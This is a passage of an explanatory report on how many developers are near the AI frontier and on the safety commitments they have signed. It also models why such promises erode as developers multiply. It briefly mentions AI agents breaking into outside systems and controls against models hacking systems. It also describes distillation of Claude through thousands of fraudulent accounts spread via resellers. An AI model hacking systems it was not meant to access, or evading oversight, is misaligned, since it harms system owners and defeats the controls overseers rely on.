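Copying takes time, though. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader continued to advance. Leaders can also copy followers, more easily when the followers publish their weights and methods, as DeepSeek does.

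Open weights let a company skip the most expensive stage of development. A company that builds on a downloaded model starts only about four months behind the best closed models. But this alone doesn't make it a near-frontier developer, because it hasn't shown that it could train such a model from scratch.

 

This route also depends on other companies continuing to publish. Baidu switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, but Alibaba and Meta have moved toward closed releases.

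### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against R1's 79.8%. A distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

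In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

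Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical records, including some that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, summarizes those records in its post but does not reproduce them. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Distillation has had prominent defenders in the United States. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) describes a letter of 24 July that Microsoft organized and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Three days later, Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but denied that it had ever sought a ban on open-weight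 models.

A company can in principle defend distillation and still object to fake accounts, and OpenAI has done both. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks for legislation to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law may not settle the matter.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, one of the three accused companies, could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. If the other two companies' exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, Moonshot collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over one billion. About four billion tokens are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model, so Claude's outputs could have made a real difference to MiniMax and Moonshot but are a poor explanation for DeepSeek's success. However, DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers, and grades can be valuable even when they are short.

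Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. A follower still needs its own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. It also needs access to the model it wants to distill, and developers can restrict that access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

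### The cost of the largest runs and the concentration of compute

An older study, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. It found that hardware made up 47–67% of development costs, research staff 29–49%, and energy the small remainder. Cheap electricity alone therefore won't get a country or company to the frontier.

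Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta also train near-frontier models, so a newcomer may have to rent compute from a competitor.

A good deal of AI compute is still outside the leading developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million a few months later. But the leaders' share is probably rising. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

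### Export controls

Chinese developers face a further barrier because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The first controls, in 2022, restricted chips that combined high computing speed with fast communication with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which communicated more slowly, and the government extended the controls to such chips in 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds. He thought the controls could not stop a company from buying that many but could stop it from getting a million.

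China's own chips don't fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and puts its cost at $6.4 billion. The world's largest data center had about that much capacity in August 2024, so Horinger is about two years behind on this measure.

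The 7% figure compares only two sites. Nationally, about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's total. Chinese companies can also use American chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centers. Export controls don't cover this because they apply to sales rather than remote access.

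Anthropic argues that closing these loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from that, and the forecast is hard to test. The United States could also loosen its restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

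### Mergers and exits

Mergers remove some developers from the count. In 2023, Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, which turned two of the four near-frontier developers of 2022 into one. When xAI became part of SpaceX, the number of developers stayed the same, but xAI gained a much larger parent company.

Like Inflection, other start-ups have lost their leaders to a bigger company while formally continuing to exist. Amazon hired the founders of Adept in June 2024, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI that August. Both start-ups then gave up training their own large models. Adept said that continuing would have required a lot of attention to fundraising.

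A developer can also leave the near-frontier group by failing to keep pace, as Mistral did. This is probably the most common kind of exit, and it happens without an announcement.

### Is the following group growing faster than the leading group?

In early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make frontier or near-frontier models, and one Chinese company. By July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Of these, only Z.ai is among the thirteen companies known to have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenRouter's rankings reflect price as much as quality, and most people who use Claude don't access it through OpenRouter. Still, the rankings show how many companies can now make a model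 that customers find good enough.

The group of developers behind the frontier does seem to be growing faster, but this depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be to count. The number of developers that can reach any fixed level of capability keeps rising, because the cost of reaching it falls several-fold a year. The number within twelve months of the frontier has barely changed since the end of 2024, so much of the growth is further back. There is little sign of growth at the frontier itself, where costs are rising and only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs.

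A breakthrough that needs little compute could let a follower into the leading group. Automated AI research could instead keep followers out, because the companies with the most chips can run the most automated researchers.

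## What have developers promised, and which of them have promised nothing?

Ten developers were at most twelve months behind the frontier in August 2026. Six of them have signed the strictest joint commitment, made in Seoul in 2024, and at least five have their own frontier safety policy. The newest of the ten, Thinking Machines, is not on the roster of any joint commitment.

### The White House commitments of 2023

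In July 2023 the Biden administration announced safety promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies named in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. According to the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would:

- have insiders and outside experts attack their models to look for dangers before major releases (red-teaming)
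- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognize AI-generated sound and images
- publish each significant new model's abilities, limitations and safety test results
- do research on societal risks such as bias
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

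The red-teaming was to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. But none of the eight commitments specifies what a company must do if it finds one of these dangers. The preamble refers to a duty to make products safe before release, without defining "safe". The companies took on the commitments immediately, so there was no deadline. Outsiders could check whether they kept them only through what the companies chose to publish.

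The promises about particular models apply only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples given of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover most leading models released since then. If it means the date of each release, they never require a company that stays slightly behind the leader to red-team its models.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the scope changed at the same time. The new wording compares a model with the same company's best existing model, which makes more sense for companies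 that are not at the frontier. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

### Seoul: a promise to stop

In May 2024, sixteen organizations agreed to the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included all seven original White House signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), as well as Cohere and IBM, which had joined the White House commitments in September 2023. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

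The signatories repeated the White House promises almost word for word and added new ones about risk thresholds. Each must decide at what point a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose that point, and give concrete examples. It must assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer may continue only if it judges that its safeguards bring the remaining risk back below that threshold. In the extreme, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

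They had to publish a safety framework containing all this by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The deadline made the Seoul commitments easier to check than the White House ones, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, though it is much harder to tell whether its thresholds are sensible or whether it has judged its own safeguards fairly. Signatories must be open about how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosure would do disproportionate harm. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models.

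The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcoming the agreement to set "red lines". But each company sets these thresholds itself and may change its approach as the science develops, as long as it publishes its reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold without breaking its Seoul commitment.

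The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer four months behind the frontier could argue that its models don't qualify, though this argument gets weaker as the developer catches up.

Developers can sign the commitments and still publish their model weights. The security promise concerns unreleased weights, and in the UK press release the Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models. The promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks should still apply to open releases, because publishing weights is a form of deployment.

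Four more companies brought the total to twenty: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and China's MiniMax and 01.AI. The landing page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the last signatories were added on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit.

### Commitments by Chinese companies

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close ties to the government. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai. The companies promised to manage risks, test their models, secure their data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

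These duties are closer to the White House commitments than to the Seoul ones because they include testing and some disclosure but no threshold at which a company must stop. Z.ai, which signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, has therefore promised considerably more than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so it may not apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

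Signatories to the safety chapter write a safety framework, set limits on acceptable risk in advance, assess each model against those limits, and report serious incidents. They also send the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. None of the earlier joint commitments gave a regulator such regular access to a company's safety documents.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires a provider to assign four roles within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the system works. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

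The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still explaining how its practices matched the Code in July 2026.

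### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, President Trump met technology executives for lunch at the White House. Six companies signed a one-page text with him: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). The text is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

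The companies committed themselves to "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
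2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, but committed to them either way.

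Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation he had with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft, and Huang helped win support for it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The accord has no penalties or timeline. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that the companies would police one another because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. That could work if customers or investors punish a company for a failed audit. But the four layers don't require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders might not hear of a failure until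 it caused an incident.

Reactions differed mainly over what should come next. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more like a finished job, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a step toward self-regulation that left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

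Pascal is right that the accord leaves the race as it was, since it includes nothing about slowing down or stopping. The outside audits could still be valuable. Under the 2023 commitments, outside experts helped look for dangers in a model. Under the accord, auditors check whether the company's controls work, which could reveal that a monitor had been switched off or that nobody had acted on its warnings. But the companies seem free to choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't define independence.

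### How the duties changed

Suppose a developer's tests suggest a new model can break into well-protected computer systems. Under the White House commitments of 2023, the developer has to test for this ability and report the results when it releases the model, as far as it responsibly can. Under the Seoul commitments, it has to compare the result with a threshold it has already published, and hold the model back if it cannot reduce the risk enough. Under the 2026 accord, it must have working controls on the model, an outside auditor who checks them and directors who make sure any problems are fixed.

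The accord covers how a company runs its safety work more thoroughly than the earlier American commitments, but it contains no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to deploy. All six companies behind the accord are also Seoul signatories, so that promise still applies to them, and the accord added no developer that had previously promised nothing.

Some of the six already had duties similar to those in the accord. OpenAI's framework included an internal advisory group and a board committee, and the EU Code had required Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to assign similar responsibilities. The accord was probably a bigger change for Meta, which had refused the Code. Meta now accepted comparable internal checks, but in a text that its chief executive had drafted and with no regulator to receive the reports.

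A later pledge, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, had a different group of signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. Six countries, including France and Canada, also signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

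### The developers' own policies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had one by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

All twelve companies are Seoul signatories, and none is Chinese. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the policies date from 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline. The deadline therefore seems to have had an effect, although Anthropic and OpenAI had policies before Seoul.

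The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety policies differ in how they define thresholds, how often they require tests, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Some include deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others include only pausing development.

### Who has promised what

The table covers the ten developers that were at most twelve months behind the frontier in August 2026. The EU column refers to the safety chapter and follows the Commission's list of August 2025. "None known" means the developer had no published policy in December 2025, or has joined the group since then without a publicly known policy.

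| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Chinese commitments 2024 | EU Code | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Refused | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes (this chapter only) | Yes | No | Yes |
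| Thinking Machines | No | No | No | No | No | No | None known |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | None known |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | None known |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | None known |
| Moonshot | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No | None known |

The next table shows how many developers have made each commitment, both among these ten and among the thirteen known to have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The thirteen include Inflection, Mistral, Nvidia, Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Thinking Machines.

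| Commitment | At most 12 months behind (10 developers) | Ever above 10²⁵ FLOP (13 developers) |
|---|---|---|
| White House 2023 | 4 (40%) | 6 (46%) |
| Seoul 2024 | 6 (60%) | 9 (69%) |
| Chinese commitments 2024 | At least 3 (30%) | At least 3 (23%) |
| EU Code, safety chapter | 4 (40%) | 5 (38%) |
| White House accord 2026 | 5 (50%) | 6 (46%) |
| Paris Call 2026 | 2 (20%) | 3 (23%) |
| Own frontier safety policy | At least 5 (50%) | At least 6 (46%) |

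The Seoul commitments have the highest coverage by either measure, but their coverage has fallen. At the end of 2024, seven of the nine developers within twelve months of the frontier had signed (78%). A year later, five of eight had (63%), and in August 2026, six of ten (60%). No signatory is known to have withdrawn. Coverage fell because two signatories, Microsoft and Mistral, fell out of the near-frontier group and two non-signatories, Moonshot and Thinking Machines, entered it. The White House commitments of 2023 covered both near-frontier developers at the end of that year, but only four of ten by August 2026.

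With groups this small, a single signature can change coverage by ten percentage points or more. Coverage has still moved in the direction one would expect when governments collect signatures at a single event and the group of leading developers keeps changing.

### Recent entrants and open-weight developers

Three of the ten developers (Moonshot, Z.ai and Thinking Machines) first came within twelve months of the frontier after 2024. Z.ai had already signed the Seoul commitments, but it was not among the twelve companies with a published policy at the end of 2025. Moonshot has signed none of the Western or international commitments.

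Thinking Machines has the emptiest row in the table. It entered the group after most of the signing events, so it may not have had a chance to sign, but it could have published its own policy without an invitation.

A company's signature may be missing because it declined to sign or because it was not invited. Meta considered the EU Code and refused it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where other companies signed the accord. The White House commitments came out of meetings with companies the US government had invited, so the absence of Alibaba or DeepSeek is weak evidence that they were unwilling. The Seoul commitments are a fairer test because Chinese companies could join, and three did.

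Four of the ten developers have not made the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks they cannot reduce enough: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their leading models, and Alibaba has published many of its own. Several of the developers whose releases would be hardest to undo have therefore not made the promise. Z.ai is the exception, because it publishes weights and has made the promise.

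There are similar gaps further from the frontier. MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, but Xiaomi, another Chinese developer whose models are popular on OpenRouter, did not. ByteDance and Aramco did not sign either, although both have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

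## Why might promises be harder to keep as developers multiply?

A developer that keeps a safety promise spends time and money on it, while its rivals share much of the benefit, such as fewer accidents and more public trust. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, treaties and polluting industries. Several of their arguments imply that promises get harder to keep as a group grows, but each rests on assumptions that AI developers only partly meet. The worked examples here compare a group of three developers with one of twelve.

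### The temptation to defect

Suppose n equal developers share a gain, G, in every period in which they all keep a promise, so each gets G/n. If one breaks the promise, it takes all of G for one period. The others then stop keeping the promise too, and there is no gain to share after that.

Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next period, so that $1 then is worth δ dollars now. Keeping the promise forever is worth G/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals G / [n(1 − δ)]. Breaking it is worth G. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good if 1 / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, which rearranges to:

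δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive how much firms must value future profits relative to present ones (the discount factor, δ) to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Applied to AI developers, this condition requires δ to be at least 0.67 with three developers and at least 0.92 with twelve. Each additional firm makes cooperation harder to sustain because it shrinks everyone's share and gives a defector more to take from the others.

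The result depends heavily on the length of a period, which is the time a defector has before the others respond. If responding takes a year, twelve developers can cooperate only if they discount the future by no more than 9% a year, while three can cooperate at up to 50%. If it takes a month, twelve can cooperate at up to 9% a month, which compounds to more than 180% a year. So cooperation is easier to sustain among twelve developers that respond to defection within a month than among three that take a year.

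AI developers can see a rival's new model on the day it comes out, but they may never learn that the rival skipped a test or switched off a monitor. They may also disagree about what counts as cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion breaks an unspoken understanding about prices. Similarly, when a developer raises its own capability threshold and publishes its reasons, its rivals have to judge whether that counts as cheating.

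Some other differences between AI developers and the firms in this model change the numbers:

- A developer that skips a safety test won't capture the whole market. If it could take only a quarter of G, twelve developers would need a δ of 0.67, the same as three in the original case.
- Developers are unequal. One that gets a share s of the gain needs a δ of at least 1 − s, so a small company with 3% of the gain needs 0.97.
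- The market is growing. If the gain doubled every year, the requirement for twelve developers would fall from 0.92 to 0.46. But growth attracts newcomers. If there were a 50% chance each year that an entrant would wipe out that year's gain, three developers would need 0.80 instead of 0.67.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that the game never ends. A developer that expects someone to gain a decisive lead within a few years has little future cooperation to lose.

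Regulators' experience suggests that even three firms may struggle to coordinate on prices without an explicit agreement. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) found that the European Commission, in its merger decisions, treated tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to markets with two similar firms. This finding shows what a regulator believed and is only indirect evidence of how firms behave.

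### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

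A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is the team's enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The parameter µ sets how much ability matters in the race. When µ is small, a team can win by cutting corners on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. The team also pays a price, because it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost are equal:

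se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is above 1, where n is the number of teams, every team takes full precautions. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, three teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.67, and the chance of disaster is 33%. With twelve teams, each chooses s = 0.17, and the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with e = 0.5 throughout.

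| What each team knows | µ = 1, 3 teams | µ = 1, 12 teams | µ = 10, 3 teams | µ = 10, 12 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 86% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Everyone's capability | 53% | 85% | 7% | 25% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are twelve teams than when there are three.

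When every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can maintain safety up to that level. With e = 0.5, shrinking the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers that level from 0.8 to 0.2.

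Extra teams are dangerous here because they tend to narrow the gap between the leader and the second team, which averages µ/(n + 1). Ten more teams well behind the second would make no difference. This is a serious objection to counting competitors at all, because a leader with one close rival could be under more pressure than a leader with eleven distant ones.

Some experimental evidence suggests that relative position matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* describes a race game in which a safe move advances a player 1 step at a cost, while an unsafe move advances them 1.5 steps but adds to the risk of a setback. The race ends at an unpredictable time, after nine rounds on average, and the leader gets a prize. When people played this game, those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe moves, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*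 (2026). They also responded to their opponent's last move. Each race had only two players, so the experiment can't show what a larger group would do.

AI developers are somewhere between the second and third rows of the table, since they publish test scores but keep their best models secret for a while. Followers also copy leaders, which keeps the gaps in capability small, whereas the model treats capabilities as independent random numbers. The model has only one race, but real developers release several AI systems a year and can react to each other. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which rules out harm from a system a few months behind the frontier.

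Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a different trade-off, between spending limited resources on speed and on safety. They too find that firms devote a larger share to speed when there are more of them. Above a critical number, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The effect of resources also depends on the number of firms. When there are few, giving each one more resources can make the outcome safer.

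### One harmful release among many

More developers can mean more danger even if they aren't competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of well-meaning people, each of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, the step happens more often than it should, because only one person has to underestimate the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

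If each developer has an independent 5% chance of releasing something harmful, the chance that at least one of n developers does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 14% for three developers and 46% for twelve.

In this example, each developer is as careful in the group of twelve as in the group of three. Compliance and durability could stay the same while the overall risk more than triples. The curse is a reason to expect promises to achieve less as developers multiply, but it doesn't explain why a developer would weaken its promises.

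The 46% figure assumes that developers' judgments are independent. But developers use similar tests and read each other's safety reports, so they may make the same mistakes. If their judgments were always identical, the risk would stay at 5% for any number of developers. The calculation also assumes that all developers are equally careful. If eleven developers each had a 1% chance of a harmful release and a twelfth had a 30% chance, the combined chance would be 37%, mostly because of the twelfth. In that case, the risk would depend more on how careful the newcomers are than on how many there are.

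Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people would hold back from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support the principle, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. The same arithmetic also applies to good deeds. If each of twelve developers has a 5% chance of discovering a danger that everyone else has missed, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. But a warning helps only if others listen, while a developer can release a harmful open-weight model without anyone's agreement, and the release is practically impossible to undo.

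### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Countries face a similar problem when they share a river or the atmosphere, because no world government can force them to keep a treaty. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) uses two models to study agreements that last only as long as members want to stay. In both, the agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

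Suppose, for illustration, that a developer loses 10 by holding back a dangerous model, but that doing so gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 4. If two developers hold back, each ends up with 8 − 10 = −2. If three do, each ends up with 12 − 10 = 2. A group of exactly three is stable because if one left, the other two would also stop holding back, and the one that left would lose its gain of 2.

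With twelve members, each gets 48 − 10 = 38. A member that leaves gets 44, because the other eleven still gain by carrying on without it. Their threat to give up if someone leaves therefore isn't believable, so members keep leaving until only three are left.

If the cost were 46 instead of 10, all twelve would have to take part for anyone to gain, and nobody would want to leave. But each would gain only 2. This fits a later result in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998), which proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though three is too many for some problems and 200 is small enough for others. The larger the total gains from cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain it.

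The AI pledges don't follow this pattern neatly. The Seoul commitments attracted more signatories than the White House commitments of 2023 and were more demanding, though signing a commitment is easier than keeping it. Unlike countries, developers may also have governments with authority over them.

### The chemical industry's voluntary program

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, public trust in the chemical industry collapsed. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program that all its members had to adopt. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The program listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress.

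King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The program had 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

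Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the program began, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. The members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test of relative performance, which compared each firm with its own earlier record. The results are only weak evidence that membership made firms worse, but they don't suggest that it made them better.

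A later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, supports this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticize King and Lenox because firms chose whether to join, and those that did may already have had more trouble cutting pollution. They corrected for this by using the features of a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found no reduction in pollution due to the program. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than that of comparable outsiders.

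Responsible Care is much like a frontier safety policy because members wrote their own targets and judged whether they had met them. But it had well over a hundred members from the start, so it can't show what happens when a group grows from three to twelve. It is better evidence of what happens without penalties or outside checks. A defender of the program replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since added a security program with outside verification.

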